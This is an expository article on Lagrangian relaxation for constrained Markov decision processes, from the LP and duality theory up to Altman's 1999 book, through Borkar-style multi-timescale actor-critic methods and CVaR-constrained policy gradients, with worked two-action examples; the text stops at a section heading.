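# Lagrangian relaxation for constrained Markov decision processes before PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian

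## Constrained decision problems and their Lagrangian theory up to Altman's 1999 book

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Lagrangian relaxation solves such problems by turning the limit into a penalty on the cost and searching for the right size of penalty. In 2019 OpenAI used the names PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian for two baseline algorithms that train neural networks this way. Operations researchers had already worked out most of the theory between 1960 and 1999, for problems in which they knew every probability in advance.

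The model without a constraint is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). A network router fits this pattern: the state is the number of packets waiting, the action is to admit or refuse the next one, and the reward counts packets delivered. The agent's rule for choosing is its policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy sometimes tosses a coin. The value of a policy is its expected total reward,

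J_R(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite.

A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a), such as the delay that each waiting packet suffers, and a limit d. The cost has an expected total J_C(π), built in the same way as J_R(π), and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if its expected cost stays within the limit, so a single run may still exceed it. Some problems have several costs, each with its own limit. Much of the older literature uses long-run averages per step instead of discounted totals.

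The Lagrangian of this problem is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that sets the price of a unit of cost. Once λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant and the rest is just the expected total of r − λc. Maximising the Lagrangian over policies is therefore an ordinary MDP with an altered reward, and any method for ordinary MDPs will do it. Write D(λ) for the maximum; this is the dual function. A feasible policy has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward, and D(λ) can never fall below the best feasible reward. Every multiplier thus gives an upper bound, and the relaxation looks for the multiplier with the lowest one. Whatever distance remains between that lowest bound and the true optimum is the duality gap. In many optimisation problems the gap is positive and the method yields only an estimate. In CMDPs it is usually zero, and the reason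 lies in a change of variables.

### Occupation measures and the linear program

J_R(π) depends on the policy in a tangled way, because a change of behaviour in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others. The occupation measure removes the tangle. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

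The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. Now take the expected reward at step t, which is the sum over all pairs of Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a) times r(s, a). Multiply by γ^t, add over all t, and exchange the order of the two sums. Since r(s, a) does not depend on t, it comes out of the inner sum, and what stands beside it is the occupation measure:

(1 − γ) J_R(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) r(s, a), and likewise (1 − γ) J_C(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) c(s, a).

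Reward and cost are both weighted sums of the same unknowns. Not every table of shares is possible, of course: the agent can only be in a state if it started there or came from somewhere. With μ(s') for the probability of starting in s', this bookkeeping reads

Σ_a ρ(s', a) = (1 − γ) μ(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s' | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s',

together with ρ(s, a) ≥ 0. These conditions are linear too. So the whole CMDP is a linear program: maximise one linear function of ρ, subject to linear equations and one linear inequality for the cost limit.

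A solution ρ determines a policy. In each state that the agent visits, π(a | s) is ρ(s, a) divided by the sum of ρ(s, ·) over all actions. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof that this memoryless policy reproduces ρ exactly, even if ρ came from a policy that used its whole history. History-dependent policies therefore do no better than memoryless ones in the discounted problem.

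### The multiplier as a dual variable

Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has a variable v(s) for each balance equation and a variable λ for the cost limit. After division by 1 − γ it reads

minimise Σ_s μ(s) v(s) + λd
subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) v(s') for all s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

For fixed λ, the inequalities are the dynamic programming conditions for an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and the smallest v that satisfies them is the best total obtainable from each state. The objective then equals the maximum of J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) over policies, plus λd, which is D(λ). Solving the dual program is therefore the same as finding the best multiplier. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the primal and dual programs have equal optimal values, so the duality gap is zero.

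With finitely many states and actions this needs nothing beyond the existence of a feasible policy. Larger problems call for more care, and the usual extra condition is strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition: some policy π₀ must stay below the limit by a margin δ > 0. The condition also keeps the multiplier from running away. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) includes a proof of a few lines. Let π* be the constrained optimum and λ* the best multiplier. Since π* maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, it does at least as well there as π₀, which means J_R(π*) ≥ J_R(π₀) + λ*δ. Hence

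λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π₀)) / δ.

The multiplier can be very large when the margin is small, and a finite multiplier may not exist when there is no margin. Suppose there is one state, the action a is any number from 0 to 1, the reward is a, the cost is a², and the limit is zero. Only a = 0 is feasible. For every finite λ above ½, the Lagrangian peaks at a positive action, a = 1/(2λ), and D(λ) = 1/(4λ) approaches the true optimum of zero as λ grows but never reaches it. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, allowed for this case and acknowledged that the Lagrangian method cannot handle it.

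Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, extended the pair of programs to countably many states and to total costs, which include discounted costs as a special case. He proved a zero duality gap under conditions that control the total costs, such as transience of the process. His remark that strict feasibility is dispensable applies only to his method of computing the optimal value by truncating the infinite state space to finite ones, though the paper is sometimes taken to support a broader claim. Earlier approximations of this kind mostly needed a Slater condition because truncation slightly changes the costs, so if the original limit is only just attainable, the truncated problem may have no feasible policy.

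### Two actions and a limit of 0.4

When the duality gap is zero, the right multiplier gives the optimal value but may not give the optimal policy. A problem with one state and two actions shows the difference. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the average cost per step may not exceed 0.4. If the agent plays A with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best feasible choice is p = 0.4, with reward 0.4.

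The Lagrangian is p − λ(p − 0.4), or (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ. Its maximum over p is

D(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.4λ.

| Multiplier λ | Best p for the Lagrangian | Average cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | any p from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The lowest bound is 0.4, at λ = 1, and it equals the true optimum. The bound on λ* from strict feasibility is also exact here: always playing B leaves a margin of 0.4 and gives up 0.4 of reward, so λ* ≤ 1. But at λ = 1 the altered reward of A is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as that of B, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including "always A", which incurs two and a half times the permitted cost. The only maximiser is "always A" when λ is below 1 and "always B" when it is above 1, so no multiplier makes p = 0.4 the unique maximiser.

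*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *ReLOAD* (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can solve a CMDP by fixing the multiplier, folding the cost into the reward and solving the resulting ordinary MDP. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a CMDP may have none. *ReLOAD* makes an exception for limits near the extremes, where one of the two objectives dominates. The example shows this, since with d = 1 the limit has no effect and λ = 0 gives "always A".

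Among policies without memory, the optimum has to randomise. An agent that can count could get the same long-run average by playing A, A, B, B, B in a loop. The linear program limits how much randomness a CMDP needs. With a single cost limit, an optimal corner of the feasible region has at most one more positive entry than there are states in use. Each of those states needs at least one action, so at most one state has two. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows more generally that, with countably many states and M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

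Engineers may prefer a deterministic controller, but requiring one can reduce the reward and makes the problem harder to solve. In the example, the best deterministic policy earns no reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows, by a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, that deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, whereas a linear program answers the same question for randomised policies.

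### From Derman's chapter to Altman's book

Linear programs for unconstrained MDPs date from 1960, when d'Epenoux treated discounted rewards and De Ghellinck and Manne treated average rewards. According to *The Linear Programming Approach*, by Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, these papers started from what is now called the dual program, rewriting the dynamic programming equations as inequalities. Constraints fit more naturally in the primal program, whose variables are state-action frequencies. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) traces the study of constrained problems to the chapter on these frequencies in Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook. Derman solved the average-cost problem by linear programming, assuming that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) removed that assumption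 by using Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition, which breaks a large linear program into smaller ones.

Average-cost problems are harder without a single recurring group of states. Hordijk and Kallenberg found that the best policy may have to change with time, and Kallenberg considers the algorithm for computing it too laborious for practical use. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy may also violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This can happen because the constraint applies to an expectation taken at the start, which links possible futures that an ordinary MDP would treat separately.

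Beutler and Ross instead used the Lagrangian to study the average-cost problem with one constraint. They solved the ordinary MDP with reward r − λc for varying λ, and proved that the cost of the resulting policy never rises as λ rises. For any two values of λ, each policy is optimal at its own value, and adding the two corresponding inequalities proves the result. One can therefore search for the critical multiplier by adjusting λ alone. If the unconstrained optimum exceeds the cost limit and some deterministic policy stays strictly below it, then the constrained optimum is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, both optimal at the critical multiplier, with a biased coin choosing between them at every step. In the two-action example, these policies are "always A" and "always B", and the coin selects A 40% of the time.

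Choosing the coin's bias is generally harder than it is there. Beutler and Ross warn that tossing a fair coin at each step to choose between two policies need not produce long-run behaviour halfway between them, because the tosses can lead the agent into states at rates that neither policy would produce. They therefore use only the fact that the cost varies continuously with the bias, which guarantees that some bias meets the limit exactly. Averaging the two policies' occupation measures does give long-run behaviour halfway between them, which is a good part of the appeal of occupation measures.

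For another decade the Lagrangian derivation covered only a single constraint, and problems with several constraints required the linear program. In 1995 the linear program that Hordijk and Kallenberg had published for several constraints was shown to follow from an unconstrained Lagrangian formulation. By then Altman had also developed the discounted theory for countably many states in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, including occupation measures, optimal memoryless policies and a linear program with infinitely many variables.

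His book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) collects this material. The publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, few lost packets and high throughput, who optimises one of them and bounds the rest. The first of the book's three parts deals with finite problems. According to Routledge's table of contents, its chapter "The Discounted Cost" has sections on "Occupation Measure and the Primal LP", "Constrained Control: Lagrangian Approach", "The Dual LP" and "Number of Randomizations". A later chapter in the same part applies the theory to flow control in a queue with one server. The second part develops the same theory for infinite state spaces, and its chapter "The Total Cost: Dynamic and Linear Programming" covers the same material as the 1998 paper, including the state truncation and a second linear program for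 mixed policies. The third part is about approximation.

All of this theory assumes that the planner knows the model, because the transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) are coefficients of the linear program. The table of contents of Altman's book lists no chapter on estimating them from data, though it does list one on sensitivity analysis, with a section on the robustness of policies. The linear program also has a variable for every state-action pair, which is manageable for a queue but impractical for a robot with a camera. Learning the multiplier from samples without a model came later, with Vivek Borkar's 2005 algorithm.

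### Does the theory survive a neural network?

Training a neural network policy optimises its parameter vector θ, not ρ directly. The constrained problem is in general not convex in θ, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes. The zero duality gap rests on linearity, so its relevance to PPO-Lagrangian and related methods is not obvious.

Nonconvexity in θ does not by itself create a duality gap, because the gap compares two optimal values, and these do not depend on the coordinates used to search for them. If a network could represent every policy, the gap would be zero however nonconvex the problem was in θ. The first theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and costs and strict feasibility. The proof averages the occupation measures of the best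 policies for two different cost limits. The set of occupation measures is convex, so some policy has the averaged measure, and by linearity its reward and cost are the averages too. The optimal reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with strict feasibility implies a zero gap.

Real networks represent only some policies. Suppose that for every policy there is a θ whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total, in every state. Then, for a single constraint, Paternain and colleagues show that the value found through the relaxation falls short of the true optimum by at most

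(B_R + λ_ε B_C) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_R and B_C bound the size of the reward and the cost, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. If the original limit leaves little room, λ_ε can be huge or infinite and the bound is then worthless. There is also a question of whether ε is small in practice. Paternain and colleagues admit that the usual networks for continuous actions output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A bell curve cannot play one action 40% of the time and a distant one 60% of the time, which is the kind of policy that a binding constraint tends to require.

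The theorem also does not make the search any easier. Paternain and colleagues assume for their algorithm that, at every multiplier, a reinforcement learning method finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within a fixed distance of the global maximum. This is the hard part for a neural network, and they support the assumption by pointing to the good performance of existing methods. They tested the scheme in an easier setting, with a lookup table on a small grid where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished with an exact planner in the inner step and shrank more slowly with one policy gradient step in its place. Coarser policies left larger gaps, and with the coarsest the agent could not learn the task.

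Their convergence theorem bounds the dual function D(λ) but does not establish whether the last policy is feasible. When the algorithm runs on the two-action example with exact maximisation and a small step size η, the agent plays only A while λ is below 1. This exceeds the limit by 0.6, so λ rises by 0.6η per round. Once λ passes 1, the agent plays only B, and λ falls by 0.4η per round. The multiplier therefore stays near 1, consistent with the theorem. The agent plays A in 40% of the rounds, which makes the average over rounds optimal even though no single round has the optimal policy.

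*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reports the same swings in a simulation of a nearly identical problem, with gradient steps for both the policy and the multiplier. The policy kept jumping between its two extremes when the multiplier moved slowly and the policy quickly, but settled at the right mixture when the speeds were reversed. The toy problem had no noise, and the post gives no full proof for the reversed scheme. According to the post, nearly all CMDP learning algorithms that separate the two speeds make the multiplier the slow one.

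## Learning the multiplier from experience: Borkar's actor-critic algorithm and its extensions, 2005 to 2013

The linear program requires known transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair. Both requirements are hard to meet even when only a few phones share a radio channel and each must save transmission power while keeping its average delay below a limit. Salodkar, Karandikar and Borkar (2007), in *Power Efficient Scheduling under Delay Constraints over Multi-user Wireless Channels*, point out that the distributions of packet arrivals and channel conditions are unknown in practice. They also calculate that one user with 8 channel conditions and room for 50 packets has 8 × 50 = 400 states, so four such users together have 400⁴, or 2.56 × 10¹⁰.

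An agent that learns from observed transitions does not need to know the transition probabilities. Vivek Borkar proposed such an algorithm in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (2005), combining an actor-critic method with a multiplier that the agent adjusts as it learns. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic*, credit him with the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists a 2002 forerunner by Vázquez-Abad, Krishnamurthy, Martin and Baltcheva, a primal-dual policy gradient method with separate timescales. Borkar's algorithm stores its values in look-up tables, so the difficulty of handling many states remained until the later extensions addressed it.

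### Three updates at three speeds

Borkar worked with long-run averages, so J_R and J_C stand here for average reward and average cost per step. The updates below follow the version that Panda and Bhatnagar analyse, with a table entry V(s) for each state in place of their weighted features. At step n the agent sees state s_n, takes action a_n, and receives reward r_n and cost c_n. The critic maintains G, an estimate of the average altered reward, C, an estimate of the average cost, and V(s), which measures how much better than average things go from state s:

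δ_n = r_n − λ_n(c_n − d) − G_n + V_n(s_{n+1}) − V_n(s_n)
G_{n+1} = G_n + α_n (r_n − λ_n(c_n − d) − G_n)
V_{n+1}(s_n) = V_n(s_n) + α_n δ_n
C_{n+1} = C_n + α_n (c_n − C_n).

The number δ_n is positive when the step turned out better than the critic had estimated. The actor then makes the action it has just taken more likely:

θ_{n+1} = θ_n + β_n δ_n ∇_θ log π_θ(a_n | s_n).

Last comes the multiplier, which rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when it is below:

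λ_{n+1} = min(M, max(0, λ_n + η_n (C_n − d))).

The cap M keeps λ bounded and must exceed the best multiplier. With M = 0.5 in the two-action example, where the best multiplier is 1, the agent would keep choosing the costly action A forever.

The step sizes α_n, β_n and η_n all shrink towards zero. Each must have an infinite sum, so that the estimates can move as far as they need to, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise dies out. The ratios β_n/α_n and η_n/β_n must also tend to zero, which makes the critic fastest and the multiplier slowest. The choice α_n = n^−0.6, β_n = n^−0.8, η_n = 1/n meets all three conditions, but the separation grows slowly. The actor's step size is only about 2.5 times the multiplier's after 100 steps and about 16 times after a million.

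Without unequal step sizes, one would use nested loops, training the policy to convergence for one value of λ, adjusting λ once, and starting again. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, explain that unequal step sizes let the two loops run in parallel. The algorithm updates the policy as if λ were constant, and updates λ as if the policy had already converged. Ordinary actor-critic methods also need two step sizes, because the critic has to evaluate a policy before the actor can improve it.

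### Why the cost gap is enough

The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies, and the multiplier λ should move towards the value that minimizes it. The envelope theorem, a standard tool of mathematical economics, shows that this does not require knowing how the best policy changes with λ, which would be very hard to estimate from samples.

Let θ_λ be the best parameters for a given λ, so that D(λ) = L(θ_λ, λ). A small change in λ alters D in two ways, directly through the penalty and indirectly through the policy:

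dD/dλ = ∂L/∂λ + (∂L/∂θ)(dθ_λ/dλ).

At a maximum ∂L/∂θ is zero, so the second term vanishes however strongly the policy reacts. Since L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), what remains is

D'(λ) = d − J_C(π_λ).

The slope of D is the limit minus the measured cost, so moving downhill on D means adding a multiple of J_C − d to λ. The multiplier update does this with its estimate C_n. The MaRDI portal's record of Borkar's paper lists *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* among its references. That paper gives a version of the envelope theorem that does not require the set of choices to be convex.

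The cancellation works only if the policy is optimal for the current λ. Suppose that in the two-action example λ has reached 3 while the actor still plays A. The cost is 1 and the gap is +0.6, so the update raises λ. But λ should fall, because D(λ) = 0.4λ in that region. Updating λ slowly gives the actor time to switch to B before such errors accumulate.

Borkar used this argument to prove asymptotic convergence for finite problems with average costs and look-up tables. The theorem does not give a convergence rate or a limit on the cost incurred during training. Proofs of this type also assume that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy and that θ and λ stay bounded. The algorithms keep them bounded by projection.

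Storing the policy as a table of action probabilities is important for optimality. If the policy is not optimal for the current λ, some state has an action better than the policy's average there. The agent visits that state with positive frequency, so shifting probability to that action raises the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian therefore has no inferior local maximum where the actor could settle, and the multiplier descends on the true dual function. However, the standard two-timescale argument also needs the actor's limit to change continuously with λ, and in the two-action example the limit jumps.

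### A run on the two-action example

Suppose action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.4. The agent always plays the best response to the current multiplier λ, choosing A in a tie. After each round, it updates λ ← max(0, λ + 0.1(cost − 0.4)), so A raises λ by 0.06 and B lowers it by 0.04. Starting from λ = 0, the agent plays A seventeen times in a row before λ first passes 1.

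| Round | λ before | Action | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.96 | A | 1.02 |
| 18 | 1.02 | B | 0.98 |
| 19 | 0.98 | A | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.04 | B | 1.00 |
| 21 | 1.00 | A | 1.06 |
| 22 | 1.06 | B | 1.02 |
| 23 | 1.02 | B | 0.98 |

Rounds 18 to 22 form a cycle that repeats for ever, with two plays of A in every five. The share of A over the whole run is 50% after 100 rounds and 41% after 1,000. It has to approach 40%, because λ is a running record of the excess cost. Adding up the updates gives

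average cost − 0.4 = λ_T / (0.1 T)

after T rounds, and since λ stays near 1 the right-hand side shrinks to zero.

The policy at the end of training is still either "always A" or "always B", even if the step size shrinks over time. Shrinking the step size makes λ converge to exactly 1, but the best response still flips every time λ crosses 1, and λ must keep crossing because the step sizes have an infinite sum.

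One can instead deploy the average by storing every policy and drawing one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and satisfies the constraint only in expectation over the draw. In this example, about four users in ten would get a controller that always breaks the limit. Averaging the parameters θ does not have the same effect. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that the averaging has to apply to occupation measures, and a policy's behaviour is not linear in its parameters.

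### From tables to features

Look-up tables are impractical for 2.56 × 10¹⁰ states. Salodkar and colleagues avoided this problem by having each phone learn its own transmission rate from its own 400 states. The base station then serves the phone with the highest rate. With this method, computation grows only linearly with the number of users. The more general solution is function approximation, in which the critic represents each state by a few features and learns a weight for each feature, while the actor has a limited set of parameters.

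Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, did this for discounted costs and several constraints. His actor estimates its gradient by simultaneous perturbation: it adds a random vector hΔ to all parameters at once, with h small and each entry of Δ equal to +1 or −1, and compares the results of simulations. In the one-sided form that Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh use, the estimate for parameter i is

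(J(θ + hΔ) − J(θ)) / (hΔ_i).

Two simulations are enough, however many parameters there are. Bhatnagar proved that the algorithm converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy. The guarantee is only local because of the approximation. With fewer parameters than states, changing θ alters behaviour in many states together, so the argument about shifting probability in a single state no longer holds.

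Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, returned to average costs and also proved almost sure convergence to a locally optimal solution. They tested the method on routing in a multi-stage queueing network with limits on the average queue lengths, and it reached a feasible point. Their citations of Altman's book, Borkar's algorithm and a microeconomics textbook document the earlier work they drew on.

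In 2013, Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh changed the constraint to a limit on the variance of the return, so that the agent accepts a lower average return for more predictable results. They published an extended version the following year. Variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, and the squared mean is not linear in the occupation measure, so the linear program's proof of a zero duality gap does not apply. Discounting adds a practical difficulty because the gradient of the variance then involves the gradient of the value function at every state, so they also used simultaneous perturbation.

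They prove convergence to a local saddle point, where the policy is locally best for the final multiplier and the multiplier is locally best for the final policy. They also prove that this policy satisfies the variance limit, but only for the variance that the critic computes from its features, which can differ from the true variance if the features are poor. This second proof also requires λ to settle below its cap, since a multiplier stuck at the cap might rise further if the cap were removed. In a traffic-light simulation, their controllers had higher but less variable long-term costs than versions without the constraint.

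The envelope argument still holds in a weaker form. If the actor settles in a local maximum that moves smoothly with λ, the indirect term still vanishes, and the cost gap is the slope of the Lagrangian's value at that maximum. But this value may lie below D(λ), so it gives no upper bound on the best feasible reward. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) explicitly credits Borkar for the slowest step, which it applies to a constraint on the average of the worst outcomes.

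### How fast, and for which policy?

For years the guarantees held only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, studied a discounted version that learns from a single trajectory. Its actor follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. According to Panda and Bhatnagar, the algorithm with look-up tables comes within ε of the global optimum after on the order of ε^−6 samples. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) extends global convergence to average rewards, using an inner loop for the critic and the natural gradient.

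Panda and Bhatnagar analyze all three updates (critic, actor and multiplier) for average costs with linear features. With step sizes proportional to n^−0.4, n^−0.6 and n^−1, respectively, the algorithm needs ε^−2.5 samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches an earlier result for actor-critic methods without constraints. The critic's step sizes do not meet the older condition that their squares have a finite sum, since the sum of n^−0.8 is infinite, but a bound after finitely many steps does not need that condition.

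Their bound isn't directly comparable with ε^−6, though its exponent looks much better, because ε measures something else. The theorem bounds the squared gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy at the best step of the run, up to an error from the features. It doesn't bound the excess cost or the distance of λ from its optimum. If the actor in the two-action example plays A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the gradient is p(1 − p)(1 − λ), which is nearly zero for "almost always A" at any moderate λ. Such a policy meets the theorem's criterion while far exceeding the cost limit. In their experiments on three simulated robot tasks, the learned policies met the cost limit. The average rewards were all close to zero, and most differences between the algorithms were within the standard errors.

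Lu and colleagues address the final policy directly, for discounted problems. They show on a constrained problem with two actions that NPG-PD, a primal-dual method from 2020, keeps oscillating while their own method settles. The main change is a bonus of τ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. In the two-action example the best response then becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)),

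which slides smoothly from A to B instead of jumping. For τ = 0.1 it equals 0.4 at λ ≈ 1.04, and the update with step size 0.1 converges to that point, its error shrinking by about a quarter per round near the end. For τ = 0.01 the curve is so steep that the same step size overshoots and the swings return. This is the general trade-off: less entropy means less distortion of the reward, but it calls for a slower multiplier.

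Lu and colleagues also add a small quadratic penalty on λ. In their simplest scheme, the agent alternates one policy update with one multiplier update, then retrains from the initial policy with λ fixed at its final value. The resulting single policy is within order ε of the optimal reward and violates each limit by at most order ε, after about ε^−5 policy gradient evaluations. Starting from a well-trained initial policy reduces this to ε^−3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many evaluations. Solving the inner problem accurately for every λ reduces it further to ε^−2 but requires nested loops. By their comparison, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* had needed ε^−6 for a single constraint and assumed that the agent might start in any state.

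These rates assume exact policy updates, though Lu and colleagues treat estimation errors separately. They also extend the ε^−3.5 result to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from fixed features, if the approximation error is at most of order ε⁴ (of order 0.0001 for ε = 0.1). The result does not cover neural networks that learn their own features.

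## Risk-constrained policy gradients and the first trust-region version, 2014 to 2017

Most of the algorithms up to 2013 limit an average cost, which can be low even if rare runs are disastrous. Suppose one delivery robot does damage worth 1 on every run, while another does none on 99 runs out of 100 and damage worth 100 on the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of 1, so a limit on J_C can't distinguish them. The variance limit of Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh can, but it also penalizes a policy for runs with unusually low cost.

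Some risk measures from finance describe only the high-cost end of a distribution. Let Z be the total cost of a single run, so that J_C is the mean of Z, and let α be a confidence level such as 0.95. The value at risk, VaR_α(Z), is the smallest number that Z stays at or below with probability at least α. The conditional value at risk, CVaR_α(Z), is the average of Z over the worst 1 − α share of runs. A chance constraint limits the probability that Z reaches a chosen threshold, which amounts to limiting the value at risk.

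| | Steady robot | Risky robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of a cost of 10 or more | 0 | 0.01 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 1 | 20 |

In the risky robot's worst 5% of runs, one-fifth cost 100 and the rest cost zero, so their average cost, the CVaR, is 20. The robot's value at risk is lower than the steady robot's, and it would satisfy a chance constraint that allows a cost of 10 or more on 5% of runs. If the damage rose from 100 to a million, the robot would still satisfy that constraint, but its CVaR would rise to 200,000.

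To estimate a tail average one seems to need to know where the tail begins. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 removes the difficulty:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) },

where (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. When ν rises a little, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate P(Z > ν)/(1 − α). The two balance where a share 1 − α of runs costs more than ν, so the best ν is the value at risk. At that point the second term is the average excess of the worst runs over ν, and the sum is their average cost. For the risky robot the best ν is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 1/0.05 = 20.

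### Three updates and one extra variable

In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) used this formula in a Lagrangian method that minimised the mean of a cost while limiting its CVaR. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, from a month earlier, used a separate cost for the constraint. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) did the same in the extended version of their paper, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, and added chance constraints. They submitted it in December 2015, and other researchers cited the preprint for years before the paper was published.

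The problem is to maximise J_R(π) subject to CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d. Its Lagrangian has one more variable than before:

L(θ, ν, λ) = J_R(π_θ) − λ( ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺]/(1 − α) − d ).

The algorithm maximises over θ and ν together and minimises over λ. It can treat ν like a policy parameter because the bracket is always at least CVaR_α(Z) − d, with equality at the ν that minimises the bracket. A policy is therefore feasible exactly when some ν makes the bracket zero or negative.

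In each round the agent completes N runs. Run j yields a total reward R_j, a total cost Z_j, and a vector g_j, the sum of ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) over its steps. With step sizes a, b and e, the updates are

ν ← ν − a λ (1 − (share of runs with Z_j ≥ ν)/(1 − α))
θ ← θ + b · average of g_j (R_j − λ(Z_j − ν)⁺/(1 − α))
λ ← λ + e (ν + average of (Z_j − ν)⁺/(1 − α) − d).

At α = 0.95, ν rises while more than 5% of runs have a cost of at least ν. The actor then makes actions from high-reward runs more likely and actions from runs whose cost exceeds ν less likely. The multiplier λ rises while the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit. As in Borkar's algorithm, the multiplier updates most slowly; ν updates fastest, and the policy updates at a rate between the two. A chance constraint doesn't need ν, and every run that crosses the threshold incurs the same penalty λ.

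The speeds separate only in the long run. In their 2014 experiment, Chow and Ghavamzadeh trained for 1,000 rounds with step sizes a = 0.01/i^0.55, b = 0.05/i^0.8 and e = 0.1/i in round i. Numerically, the multiplier's step size was the largest of the three for the first 32 rounds, and it was still half the policy's at the end.

At α = 0.95, only about one run in twenty incurs a penalty, and the formula multiplies that penalty by twenty, so the gradient is noisy. Chow and colleagues set N to 500,000 in one experiment and to a million in another. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* proposes importance sampling, which generates bad runs more often and then gives them less weight. But the standard scheme requires the transition probabilities, so the paper instead uses a heuristic based on the policy's own probabilities.

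If λ settles at its cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and resumes. This procedure relies on the strict feasibility that Chow and colleagues assume, because the doubling would never stop if the algorithm could reach no policy that met the limit.

### What a tail constraint does to the theory

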